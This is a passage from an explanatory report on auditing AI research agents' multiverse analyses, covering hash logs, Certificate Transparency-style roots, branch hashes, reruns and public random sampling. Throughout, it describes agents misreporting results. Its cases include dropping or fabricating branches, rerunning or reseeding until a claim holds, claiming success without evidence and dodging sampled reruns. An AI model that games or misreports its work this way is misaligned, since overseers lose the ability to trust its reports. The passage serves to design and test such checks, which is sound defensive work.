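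Such a proof shows that a record is in the tree, but not that it is the only one for its branch. If the agent ran F2-O1-C3-E4 ten times, the operator could prove that the tenth attempt is included without disclosing the other nine. Publishing the number of records along with the root helps, because a tree with 201 records cannot come from 192 branches that each ran once. Somebody has to see the whole log to identify the extra nine. If the log is confidential, that could be an auditor whom both sides accept.

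The operator also needs to publish the root somewhere they cannot later replace it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, serves a similar purpose on the web by listing the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Google engineers designed it after intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, produced false certificates for Google and other sites in 2011. Browsers such as Chrome now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that the issuer submitted it to public logs.

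Each of these logs is a Merkle tree that only grows. Its operator regularly signs the current root and the number of records. Anyone can ask for a short proof that a certificate is in the tree, or that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records in the same order. The second proof would fail if the operator had removed or altered a record. An operator could still show different trees to different people, and outsiders can discover this only by comparing the roots they have received.

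A harness could submit the hash of each record to a log of this kind as soon as the run ended. The logged runs could then be compared with the manifest, which lists the branches that should be there. Certificate Transparency relies on the same kind of comparison, since website owners know which certificates they ordered and can spot the others. The log would not show whether a result was right, just as Certificate Transparency doesn't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate.

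### Matching the report to the log

A reader with the manifest, the log and the results files can check the report with a script. The script first recomputes the hashes and compares the last one, or the root, with the published value. For each planned branch, it collects all the attempts and picks the one that counts under the manifest's rule, normally the first to finish. It checks the hash of that attempt's results file and compares the number in it with the number in the report, allowing for rounding. Finally, it lists every attempt that the report leaves out and every reported row that no attempt supports.

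The four kinds of discrepancy in the tutoring study would look like this, provided that every run went through the harness:

| What the agent did | Rows in the report | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| left out the 64 reading branches | 128 | runs of all 192 branches |
| reran 20 branches until they supported the claim | 192 | about 282 attempts |
| filled in 42 branches that it never ran | 192 | runs of only 150 branches |
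| ran 48 branches without the controls on their labels | 192 | runs of all 192 branches, 48 with the wrong command or code |

In the second case, the log can also be used to correct the supportive share. Counting only the first attempt at each branch brings it from 35.4% back to the correct 25%. In the last case, the counts agree, so only someone who reads the commands or the code will notice the problem.

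Branch identifiers make this matching far more reliable. Without them, the obvious test is whether a reported number appears anywhere in the agent's files. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data, that test accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that came from the wrong source. They built a stricter checker, which compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on each matching value in the files. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different false values, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies a number only if its match is good enough and better than the match for every false value. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify it.

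Human readers could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified. But the checker certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and the readers could trace most of the others too, so a missing certificate is not evidence of misconduct. A log organised by branch avoids most of the guesswork about which file each number should come from.

With a record of every attempt, software can also correct p-values for unreported tests. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes papers from raw data, keeps a list of all the tests the agent attempted, including those that did not support its hypothesis. When the agent reports two or more p-values, the software corrects them for the number of tests the agent ran, not the number it reported. The simplest such correction divides the usual cutoff of 0.05 by the number of tests. An agent that ran 40 tests and reported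 five would then have to meet a cutoff of 0.00125 instead of 0.01.

The same software rejects a result if the agent never loaded the data or if a reported number does not appear in a program's real output. The second rule also checks only that something is present, so a real number from the wrong run could pass, although a later check matches the paper's claims to the recorded analyses. Li and colleagues ran the system on 36 data sets, and two AI judges gave the papers an average of 7.7 out of 10 for factual accuracy. One paper, on condensed matter, scored 1.0 after the same checks.

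### Checks before and after each run

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested whether software could stop an agent from reporting success without evidence from MLflow, a program for recording machine-learning experiments. Before each task is run, three AI agents review a list of the evidence it must produce and reject the list if, for example, the run's identifier is only a placeholder. After the run, the software checks MLflow's records to see whether the run exists, whether it finished and whether all the required files are there.

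Chen ran eight tasks under three conditions with the same model. When the agent was told to reflect on and criticise its own work but had no checks, it claimed success on all eight tasks and had evidence for none. With only the check after the run, Chen counted two unsupported claims out of eight. With both checks, there were none. Seven tasks passed and the first check blocked the eighth. The checks increased the total time for the eight tasks from 24 minutes to 26.

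The fall from two to none overstates the benefit of the earlier check. In Chen's own accounts of those two tasks, the check after the run detected the missing evidence and blocked both claims. The earlier check usefully prevented two wasted runs, but the later check would have kept the two false claims out of the report anyway. Each condition also had only one run per task, so even the larger drop from eight to two rests on very little data.

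A bigger limitation for a multiverse is that the second check need not compare the number in the report with the number in the file. It confirms that the run and its files exist and, if the task specifies any metrics, tests whether the recorded values fall within a given range. In Chen's example, a measure of the model's error has to lie between 0 and 5. For a p-value the natural range is 0 to 1, so a branch with 0.055 in its results file would pass even if the report gave 0.045. Checking that the two numbers match would be just as easy to program.

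Chen also argues that the evidence is tamper-resistant because nobody can fake a run's identifier without logging to MLflow. But in this design the agent's own code does the logging, so the agent can log results that it made up. It can also forget to log its files, as it did in one of the two failed tasks.

### Giving auditors the logs

An automated system can select among its experiments long before it writes anything. Luo and colleagues had two systems choose the best of five candidate experiments, first with their real scores and then with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate with the real scores, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials with the reversed ones. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Readers can't detect this selection in a paper that presents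 only the winning experiment, but a log would include the other four.

They then measured how much the logs help an auditor. For each of four faults, including this kind of selection, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and asked an AI model to identify the faulty ones. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. For selective reporting, the share of faulty projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

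Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings would be correct. The logs in this experiment were also accurate. When a fault was rare, the researchers inserted it into existing projects by hand and, for leaked test data, changed the logs to match. A script that counts attempts detects missing or repeated branches more reliably than a model reading the log. An AI auditor is more useful for judging whether a branch's code matches its label.

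Most developers do not release what either kind of check needs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 runnable automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released seeds or execution traces. The share with usable logs may be even lower, because a system counted if it released only seeds, which do not reveal how many other runs there were.

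## Tying each branch to its exact data, code and settings

Suppose the agent in the tutoring study finds a mistake in its script after running 150 of the 192 branches, corrects it and runs only the remaining 42. The log contains every run, and every number in the report matches its results file, but the table mixes results from two versions of the code. A reader who compares a branch from the first group with one from the second would attribute any difference to the analysis choices, though the correction may have caused some of it. To avoid this error, the reader needs to know exactly which data, code and settings each branch used.

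### A hash for each branch

Small differences between machines aside, five things determine a branch's result: the data, the code, the option values, the software environment and the seed. The harness can combine them into a single branch hash:

$$B = H(d \,\|\, c \,\|\, o \,\|\, e \,\|\, s)$$

Here *d*, *c*, *o* and *e* are the hashes of the data file, the script, the option values and the environment, *s* is the seed, and ‖ means joining end to end. Two runs with the same *B* used the same five inputs.

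*B* shows that something changed but not what, so the harness should also store the parts. The two branches below both exclude pupils who changed school, use the mathematics score and weight the untutored pupils. The second adds class size to the controls. The table gives only the first four characters of each hash.

| Component | F2-O1-C3-E4 | F2-O1-C4-E4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 9b41 | 9b41 |
| Code | c07e | c07e |
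| Option values | 51fa | e83d |
| Environment | 2d96 | 2d96 |
| Seed | 20411 | 20411 |
| Branch hash | a4c8 | 70b2 |

The option values and the branch hash differ, as they should. A difference in any other row would need an explanation. If the data hashes differed, somebody changed the file between the runs or one run read another copy, so part of the gap between the two estimates might have nothing to do with class size. A different code hash points to an edited script, and a different environment hash usually means that somebody updated a package. A different seed may have an innocent explanation, or the agent may have changed it to get a different result, in which case the log should contain an earlier attempt.

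The same comparison works for the whole grid. If all 192 branches share one script and one seed, they should have 192 different option hashes but only one data hash, one code hash, one environment hash and one seed. In the opening example there would be two code hashes, one for 150 branches and one for 42, and the agent would have to run the 150 again. The manifest should state how many different values to expect, because this depends on the design. If each branch has its own script, for example, there will be 192 code hashes.

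The harness has to hash the option values that the script received, not the label. If the agent had put the wrong setting in the command for the 48 mislabelled branches that ran without controls, each would have the same option values as a branch labelled "none", and the grid would have only 144 different option hashes. Hashing the labels would give 192 different hashes and hide the mistake.

An analyst can know all five ingredients before the first run, so the manifest can list the 192 branch hashes beside the identifiers. Any later correction to the script changes every hash and requires an open amendment, so it makes sense to fix the obvious bugs before listing the hashes. The agent can do this without seeing a real result by shuffling the tutoring column before it runs the script.

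### How pipeline tools use hashes

Analysts already use hashes like these, mainly to save computing time. A pipeline tool divides an analysis into steps, records what each step depends on, and reruns a step only when something it depends on has changed. Landau describes such a tool for R in *The {targets} R package user manual*, and argues that when every step is up to date, this is evidence that the results match the code and data. The version documented in rOpenSci's *Package 'targets'* (2026) still works this way.

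rOpenSci's *Data and metadata management* sets out the mechanism. For each step, targets stores separate hashes of the command, of everything the step directly depends on and of the saved result, together with the seed, the running time and any warnings or error. On the next run it goes through a fixed list of rules. A step is out of date if it has no record, if it failed last time, or if its command, dependencies, saved result or seed has changed.

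If the agent in the tutoring study corrects a function that only the matching branches use, targets will rerun those 48 branches and skip the other 144. If the mistake is in code that all the branches share, targets will rerun everything, which is what the opening example needed. The tool also derives each step's seed from the step's name, so an agent that must name its steps after the manifest's identifiers has much less room to try several seeds.

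An up-to-date pipeline is still weaker evidence than it sounds. Users can switch off most of the rules that mark a step as out of date. The tool also doesn't store the version of R or its packages, so by default every step is still marked up to date after a statistics package is updated. And because the tool tracks only the project's current state, a branch that ran ten times looks the same as one that ran once, so the harness's log is still needed to show how many times each branch ran.

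The package managers Nix and Guix store each package under a name that contains a hash of what went into building it, including the compiler and the other packages it needs. Changing any of these changes the name, so a list of the names works well as a hash of the software environment.

### When matching hashes mislead, and when different ones do

A file's hash can change even when its meaning doesn't. Saving the pupils' records in another program, for example, may change the line endings or turn 0.5 into 0.50, which changes the data hash although every score is the same. Too many false alarms will lead readers to ignore the real ones. One remedy is to convert files to a standard form before hashing them. The R package targets does this for functions by removing comments and standardising the spacing, so tidying the code doesn't trigger a rerun.

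Standardising a file before hashing it can also hide changes that affect the results. If two untutored pupils are equally similar to a tutored one, a matching program may pick whichever comes first in the file. Two files with the same rows in a different order could then give different estimates, yet share a hash if the rows are sorted before hashing. It is safer to keep hashes of both the original file and the standardised version. If only the original file's hash differs, the change is probably one of format, and a rerun can show whether it affects the estimates.

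Unpinned libraries cause the opposite problem, where the hashes match but the analyses differ. A script that loads a statistics package without naming a version gets whichever version the computer has, and the script's hash stays the same. Often the script fails. Brueckner and colleagues cite a test by Samuel and Mietchen of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose declared software could be installed. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and only 879 of those gave the original result. Missing or unloadable libraries were the most common cause of failure. More than a quarter of the notebooks that finished gave a different result, and these are more worrying for a multiverse than the failures because no error message flags them.

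A container or a list of package versions solves this problem if the record includes its hash. The harness should hash the container's contents rather than record only its name, because a name such as "latest" can later refer to a different container. The harness should also make this record itself instead of relying on the agent's own list of the software it used, which is what Brueckner and colleagues' assistant usually delivered.

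A harness that hashes only the files in the project folder would also miss changes in live data. If the script downloads the pupils' records at the start of each branch and the school authority corrects 30 scores at noon, branches run before and after noon use different data. The agent should download the data once, save and hash the copy, and run the branches without network access. Saving a copy matters even for well-kept sources, because their owners revise them. Gao and Xiao had to rebuild most of their finance papers' data from 2026 versions of databases that the original authors had used years earlier.

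In a notebook, an analyst can run blocks of code in any order, and the blocks share one memory. Suppose one block removes the pupils who are often absent. If the agent then runs a branch labelled "all pupils" without reloading the records, those pupils are still missing. The hashes of the notebook's text, the data file and the option values still match, because they don't cover what was in memory. Running each branch from start to finish in a new process prevents this.

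### Checking the code against the label

Even a correct branch hash only identifies the code and doesn't show whether the code applied its settings. A script might receive the setting "last year's score and family income", ignore it, and fit a model without controls. Then 48 of the 192 branches would be mislabeled, even though every branch hash would be unique and correct.

One way to keep each branch's label matched to its code is to generate both from a single source. Boba, a tool by Liu, Kale and colleagues (2020), does this. The analyst writes one script, using a placeholder with a list of values for small differences between branches, such as a cutoff, and alternative blocks of code for larger ones, such as the choice of model. Boba then writes a separate script for each allowed combination and a table listing the choices in each script.

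The smallest example in the Boba paper has a cutoff with two values and a model that is either standard or Bayesian. The Bayesian model requires a further choice between two options, so there are 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 scripts. Another example rebuilds a published multiverse with five choices, whose original code used five nested loops. Unless the analyst took precautions, an error partway through such a program would end it before it saved any results. The Boba version produces 120 separate scripts, so one can crash without affecting the rest. MU Collective's *multiverse* offers a similar approach inside R notebooks, but it assembles the branches' code internally as it runs them, so the notebook is the natural file to hash.

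For the tutoring study, this reduces the reading from 192 scripts to the shared code and 15 options (4 + 3 + 4 + 4). Someone still has to read these, because Boba treats the analyst's code as plain text and can't check what it does. If the block labelled "last year's score and family income" contains an empty list of controls, Boba will copy the mistake into 48 scripts. It also won't detect a later line in the shared code that resets the controls.

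Comparing scripts that should differ in only one option helps to find such mistakes. The scripts for F2-O1-C3-E4 and F2-O1-C4-E4 should be identical except where the second adds class size. If they are identical throughout, the option has no effect. The grid has 1,056 pairs of branches that differ in one option, which is too many to read, but software can compare them all and group identical differences. The four choices allow only 21 swaps of one option for another, so the comparisons should produce 21 distinct differences. A twenty-second difference means that at least one script contains something the others don't. Some options need different code in different combinations, so the extra difference may be legitimate, but somebody should check it.

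Such oddities arise easily when an analyst repairs one branch and forgets the others. Gu, Jun and Althoff (2022), in *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis*, built an extension to Boba that compares a repaired script with the old one and suggests the corresponding change to the common source. The 13 analysts they watched using it had more trouble understanding which choices made up which branch than carrying repairs over.

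The extension can also run a small set of branches that together include every option at least once. In seven multiverses, this cut the number of runs by more than 98%. In the tutoring grid, four branches would be enough to cover all 15 options. This method finds most crashes quickly, but it can miss one that occurs only when two particular options are combined. It also relies on error messages, which a badly specified model may not produce, as Gu and colleagues point out.

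Observation counts can expose some of these silent mistakes. Suppose there are 5,000 pupils, of whom 400 changed school, 600 were often absent and 100 did both. The four sample filters should leave 5,000, 4,600, 4,400 and 4,100 pupils. If a branch is labelled as excluding pupils who were often absent but has 5,000 observations, its filter can't have been applied. Counts may legitimately fall further if class size is missing for some pupils or if matching leaves some without a partner, but every such fall should be traceable to the code.

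Gao and Xiao's study suggests how informative observation counts can be, though it compared reproductions with published papers, not branches with each other. Among the 163 claims that they failed to reproduce and had both counts for, 141 had a count that differed from the published one by more than 1%. But the counts also differed for some claims that they did reproduce, and across 278 papers the correlation between the gap in the count and the gap in the estimate was only 0.28.

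A missing control variable usually leaves the count unchanged, so for regressions it helps to save the list of coefficients with each result. If a branch is labeled as controlling for family income but the list has no coefficient for it, the label is wrong.

### Gao and Xiao's audits of 324 multiverses

Gao and Xiao's finance study reports the error rate of agents that had a precise plan to follow. They examined 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, which are events, such as a new state law, that affect some firms and not others. The agents reproduced each paper's main estimate as closely as they could, then varied the analysis to produce 62,409 specifications in grids with a median size of 192.

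Many agents shared the work, about 88 for the median paper. Each agent started afresh with written instructions and only the files it needed, and none checked its own work. The agents that rebuilt the data were not allowed to estimate the effect, so they couldn't adjust the sample to suit the result.

To build the grid, one agent listed every analysis choice. The median paper had 26 choices with 215 options between them. A second agent rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and rejected the 21% it rated invalid. It then combined the remaining options for the four to eight most important choices into a grid of 100 to 250 specifications. It also fixed a single method of computing p-values for the whole grid, including the number of resamples. All of this happened before any agent had estimated an alternative specification.

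A third agent wrote and ran the script. When set to the paper's own choices, the script had to give the same estimate as the earlier reproduction. Any multiverse analysis could include a similar useful test by computing one branch with a separate program. A fourth agent, the implementation auditor, compared the script with the grid and the data and recomputed three randomly drawn specifications. Another agent corrected the errors, and the audit could run for up to four rounds.

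Ordinary scripts checked the files between steps. One rejected any grid that included an invalid option for a choice it varied. It didn't check the choices that a grid held fixed, and 40 of the 324 grids fixed one of these at an invalid option, usually the one used in the original paper. Another script reran the code that wrote the report and accepted the report only if the new copy was identical byte for byte. Gao and Xiao then analysed only files that still matched the hashes from each paper's final check. Those hashes cover the grid script, the results and the report, but not the data or the software environment, so they can reveal later changes to the covered files but can't fully identify a branch.

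The implementation audits found the following:

| | Critical | Serious |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in the first audit | 67 | 371 |
| Papers with at least one | 49 (15%) | 186 (57%) |
| Errors still open after the last audit | 0 | 108 |
| Papers with at least one still open | 0 | 69 (21%) |

A critical error makes the estimates unreliable, while a serious error affects some specifications or their interpretation. Without the audits, about one multiverse in seven would have contained estimates that the auditor considered unreliable.

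The error rate in unaudited multiverses could be higher or lower. An agent told only to "run a multiverse" has no written grid to follow and no known estimate to match, which should make mistakes more likely. But rebuilding a finance paper from several databases is harder than analysing one tidy file of pupils' records. A reader shouldn't trust even a complete multiverse until someone has read the code or recomputed a sample of the branches.

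Of the 108 open errors, 61 concerned diagnostics or documentation, and 33 affected only the p-values or other measures of uncertainty. The other 14, in 13 papers, could change the estimates. Two AI coders sorted the errors, and a third settled disagreements. The errors stayed open because, after the first round, the pipeline sent serious errors for correction only if the same audit had also found a critical one. As a result, 4% of the papers entered the final analysis with a known error that could change their estimates. A stricter rule would have prevented this but required more rounds.

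### What an AI auditor can miss

The zero in the table means that the auditor reported no critical errors at the end, which the pipeline guaranteed by not passing a grid while the auditor still reported any. It doesn't measure how many errors the auditor missed. Gao and Xiao report no test in which they planted known errors and counted how many the auditor caught. Such a test would be easy to run, for example by removing a control variable from 48 branches and checking whether the auditor flagged the omission.

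Recomputing three branches is much more likely to catch widespread errors than rare ones. In a grid of 192 branches with 48 wrong, a random sample of three includes at least one wrong branch 58% of the time. With 12 wrong branches the chance falls to 18%, and with one it is below 2%. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 12 wrong branches, the auditor would need to recompute a little over 40. Reading the script also improves the odds of catching errors, particularly in shared code, but how much is unknown.

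An auditor can also share the misunderstanding that caused the error. Gao and Xiao's script-writing agent and its auditor were different Claude models. If the tutoring plan excludes pupils who are "often absent" without defining the term, two similar models may both interpret this as missing 10% of lessons, and the recomputed estimate will match exactly. A model from another company, or a person who writes new code from the label without seeing the original script, might choose a different definition and expose the ambiguity. Defining the term precisely in the manifest would be better still.

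Recomputing a branch from the same data does not reveal errors in the data. In Gao and Xiao's study, separate reviewers compared the rebuilt samples with the papers' descriptions. After two reviews, 115 of the 324 papers still had at least one gap that the reviewers considered fixable, and every branch in such a paper's grid has the same gap.

The scripts that check the agents need testing too, since one script passed the two incomplete grids that Gao and Xiao later discarded. In two other cases, they discarded a stage because the agents had replied to a message from the researchers instead of doing the work. Some grids also contained results for a second estimate that the scripts did not check, and Gao and Xiao left those results out of their analysis.

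## Rerunning branches and comparing the results

Once a branch's data, code, option values, environment and seed are recorded, someone else can rerun the branch and check whether the result is the same. This is the most direct test for invented results. If the agent in the tutoring study made up 42 of its 192 rows, rerunning any of those 42 will almost certainly give a different number from the one reported, because a plausible guess won't match a real estimate to several decimal places. Rerunning won't detect the problem in the 48 branches that ran without the controls named in their labels, since the script will leave the controls out again.

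### Rerunning one branch

To rerun branch F2-O1-C3-E4, which excludes pupils who changed school and weights the untutored pupils, the reader restores the environment from its container and checks the hashes of the container, the pupils' records and the script. If any hash differs from the original run's, a different estimate will mean very little. The reader then runs the script in a new process, without network access, using the recorded option values and seed 20411, and compares the new results file with the original.

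Ideally, whoever reruns the branches had no part in the analysis. *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (Bennett, 2025) describes how a group of theoretical physicists tests its work. A co-author who didn't write the code receives only the files that the group will publish and has to reproduce every figure and table from the written instructions, at first without help. Bennett also recommends that the tester use a different operating system. An agent that reruns its own work in its own folder may succeed only because of a leftover file that nobody else will have.

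Reruns often take little time. If each branch of the tutoring study takes 41 seconds, all 192 take a little over two hours, so the reader may as well rerun them all.

### Identical files and tolerances

The strictest comparison is byte by byte. The reader hashes the new results file and compares the hash with the one in the log. The results file must not contain the time of the run or the name of the computer, because either could change the hash even when the results are the same.

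If the hashes differ, the reader needs a tolerance for comparing the numbers. Bennett's group expects identical output on the same type of machine with the same parallel settings. Otherwise it accepts differences "much smaller" than the statistical error, a phrase the guide deliberately leaves undefined. That is too vague for checking an agent's report, though it may be fine among colleagues. The manifest could, for example, allow an estimate to differ by at most 1% of its standard error. The analyst has to set this figure before anyone sees a mismatch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab on inconsistent model outputs, criticises the common habit of loosening the tolerance when a test fails.

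P-values from a bootstrap need their own tolerance. With 1,000 resamples and the original seed, a rounding difference that changes whether one resample counts as extreme moves the p-value by 0.001, so a tolerance of 0.002 would be reasonable. If nobody recorded the seed, the reader has to use fresh draws, and two correct runs of a branch with a p-value near 0.055 can easily differ by 0.02. A tolerance that wide would also accept a false report of 0.045 for that branch.

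Even a tiny difference can move a p-value from just below 0.05 to just above it. The reader should separately list the branches where this happens, because they pass the tolerance test but change the headline share of supportive branches.

### Why honest reruns differ

Random seeds are the easiest cause of differing results to fix. If an analyst sets one seed for the entire grid, the branches share a single stream of random numbers. Each branch's draws then depend on which branches ran before it, so its results can still differ when it is rerun. Setting a separate seed for each branch solves this.

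The order of arithmetic also affects results, because computers keep only a limited number of digits. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. When a program divides a sum among several processor cores, the number of cores affects the order. The differences are usually far too small to matter in a regression, but they change the file's hash. Running each branch on a single core fixes this. Each branch then runs more slowly, but an eight-core computer can run eight at once, so the whole grid takes little longer.

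Library versions probably cause more of the large differences. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) found 324 notebooks that ran without errors but didn't reproduce the published results. Only one of them came with a list of the packages it needed, compared with at least 353 of the 879 that gave identical results. Random draws or changing data could also explain a mismatch, but Samuel and Mietchen wouldn't expect those causes to line up so closely with missing package lists. A container keeps the versions fixed, but it often takes up several gigabytes and preserves any security flaws in the old software.

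Rerunning a computation on the same graphics processor (GPU) changes the result only for some operations. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got identical results. Results can vary when each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, because the order of addition changes from run to run. Programmers can usually avoid such operations with little extra computation, but for one step in training language models, a common version that avoids them needs 40% more. A different GPU model or software version can also change the result, so the record has to include both. Nothing in the tutoring grid needs a GPU, so the simplest remedy is to run it without one.

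### Branches that call a language model

Suppose the tutoring study also measured the quality of an essay by each of the 5,000 pupils, and a language model on a company's servers graded the essays. Such a model normally picks each word partly at random. Users can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next word, but the answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

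When the same prompt gets a different answer on a rerun, the main cause is a change in batch size. A server processes each prompt in a batch with other people's requests, and the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, the answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found the same problem in image generators, where a fixed seed does not guarantee the same image if batches differ. Its authors knew of no remedy that anyone had tested on such models.

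For text, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the low-level routines, called kernels, so that they always add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after some tuning. Engineers disagree about whether this slowdown is tolerable in commercial use. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing a repeatable answer can cut the output of its whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating the answer with the fast kernels, then checking it and going back to correct it where it differs from the repeatable version. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard kernels but always processes 256 slots at a time, which wastes computing power when few of them are in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes repeatable kernels that the company wrote specially for a very large model, with negligible slowdown.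 *Vosti* (2026) gives a formal proof that its software returns the same answer to the same request, under stated assumptions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repeatability in large models is an engineering problem and not a fundamental limit, which seems right given these results.

But only whoever runs the servers can install such kernels. A research team that uses a hosted model gets repeatable answers only if the provider offers them, and the provider may also replace or withdraw the model. The team can instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, or store every response and reuse the stored copies in reruns.

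Fujimura took the second route. The agent saved each request to the other model along with the response, and a single command then regenerated the reported numbers without calling any model. The reviewer, which had no access keys, could therefore rerun each study for free. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) describes stricter software for the same purpose. The software identifies each call by its input, its attempt number and the steps that led to it, and returns a stored response only if all of these match and the response still has its original hash. Otherwise the rerun stops. In 155 test replays the software made no outside calls, and it detected all 1,470 alterations the researchers made to stored records.

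Replaying stored essay grades shows that the estimates follow from those grades, but not that the model gave them. An agent could have written the 5,000 grades itself and hashed the file. New calls to the model test this, but they cost money and the answers vary. It makes sense to replay all the stored responses, which should reproduce the estimates exactly, and then send perhaps 200 randomly chosen essays to the model again. To judge the new grades, the reader needs to know how often the model's grade changes when it grades the same essay again. The team can measure this beforehand by having the model grade some essays twice. If the model repeats its own grade for 95% of essays but matches the stored grade for only 60%, the stored grades need an explanation.

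### How often honest code fails to reproduce its results

Human researchers' code often fails this test. *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 1,000 results from 168 research teams that had answered the same six questions. Running a team's code on the same raw data gave exactly the same result only 52% of the time. The rate was higher for teams with better coding skills and lower for more technical questions. Pérignon and colleagues found no link between the rate and the researchers' seniority or peer reviewers' ratings. The researchers greatly overestimated how reproducible their work was.

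The notebooks that Samuel and Mietchen tested did worse. Of the 10,388 with installable packages, only 12% ran without an error and 8% gave the original results. Samuel and Mietchen did not try to repair notebooks by hand, and many of the faults would have been easy to fix, such as a missing package or a file path that existed only on the author's computer. Such mistakes are common. Even the sample code for generating seeds in Bennett's guide uses a variable it never defines, so it would crash as printed.

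Reproducing a result without the original code is harder still. Gao and Xiao's agents came close to the published main estimate for 42% of the 305 finance claims they could compare. The rate was 46 percentage points higher when the agents found the original data or code.

A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence of misreporting. Suppose that 10 of the 192 branches are misreported, and that the accurately reported ones fail to match as often as the finance results did. Rerunning the grid would produce about 97 mismatches, 87 of them from accurately reported branches. If a container and recorded seeds reduced the failure rate for those branches to 1%, there would be about 12 mismatches, 10 of them from misreported branches. The example is simplified, since accurately reported branches tend to fail in groups with a shared cause, but it shows why restoring the environment is worth the effort.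 Agents can help by supplying a command that regenerates their results. In a comparison of three systems by Brueckner and colleagues, only their own assistant usually did this.

The direction of the mismatches is more informative than their number. Rounding and software version changes should make some results more favourable to the claim and others less. If 12 reruns disagree with the report and all 12 are less favourable, chance is an unlikely explanation, although a single changed default setting could still shift every branch in the same direction.

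### Rerunning a random sample

Some grids take too much computing time to rerun in full, for instance if each branch needs a day on a GPU. The reader can then rerun a sample, which should be random because a reader who picks the branches may bias the result. Brodeur et al. (2026) warn that researchers who reproduce published work might selectively report insignificant results, and that picking papers that already look doubtful would make the literature seem less reliable than it is. In their project, only 13.6% of teams worked on a study they had been assigned.

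Suppose that m of the N branches are false and the reader reruns k of them. There are C(N, k) equally likely samples, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The samples that miss every false branch consist entirely of the N − m honest ones, and there are C(N − m, k) of those. So the chance of missing them all is

$$P(\text{miss all}) = \frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

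For the tutoring grid, with N = 192, the chance of catching at least one false branch is:

| False branches | 10 reruns | 30 reruns | 50 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16% | 26% |
| 10 | 42% | 83% | 96% |
| 42 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The reader would need to rerun 183 of the 192 branches to have a 95% chance of catching a single false one. The number of reruns needed depends mainly on the share of branches that are false, so a much larger grid with the same share needs few extra reruns. If 5% are false, 59 reruns have a 95% chance of catching at least one, even in a grid of billions.

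The formula can also put an upper limit on the number of false branches. If 30 random reruns all match, the reader can be 95% confident that at most 16 branches are false, which is still enough to matter if all 16 support the claim. A reader who mainly suspects exaggeration has a better chance of catching it with the same number of reruns by sampling only the rows that support the claim. If 10 of 48 such rows are false, 12 reruns have a 96% chance of catching at least one, about the same as 50 reruns drawn from the whole grid.

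These figures hold only if rerunning a false branch always exposes it. If half of the 30 reruns crash, the reader has only 15 results, and the chance of catching at least one of 10 false branches drops from 83% to 57%. The reader should count a crashed rerun as unresolved, not as a pass. Otherwise, an agent could protect its invented rows by attaching code that doesn't run.

The draw has to come after the agent has committed to its results. An agent that knew which 30 branches the reader would pick could run those honestly and invent the other 162. The agent should publish a hash of the complete results table before the draw. The reader could then draw the sample privately, but outsiders would have to trust that the reader chose fairly. Using a public random value removes the need to trust either side. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes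 the usual method, in which someone publishes a statement S, waits for a later random value R, and seeds the draw with the hash of S and R together. In some election audits, officials similarly fix the list of ballots, then use a public seed to choose which ones to check by hand.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a suitable source of random values, called a beacon. It regularly publishes 512 new random bits with a timestamp, a signature and a hash linking them to earlier values. NIST lists audits among the beacon's uses, because auditors cannot bias the selection and the people under audit cannot know it in advance. The agent's statement has to specify exactly which beacon value it will use. Otherwise, somebody could wait for a value that selects only honestly reported branches.

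### Picking a lucky seed

A perfect match doesn't show that the agent tried only one seed. On a branch whose p-value would settle at 0.055 with enough resamples, an agent that tries ten seeds with 1,000 resamples each has a more than 90% chance of getting at least one result below 0.05. If it records only that seed, every rerun will reproduce the significant result exactly. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (Williams and Schuler, 2026) gives the example of a statistician whose drug trial shows no effect, and who then reruns the planned analysis with a new seed, finds a significant effect and submits that result.

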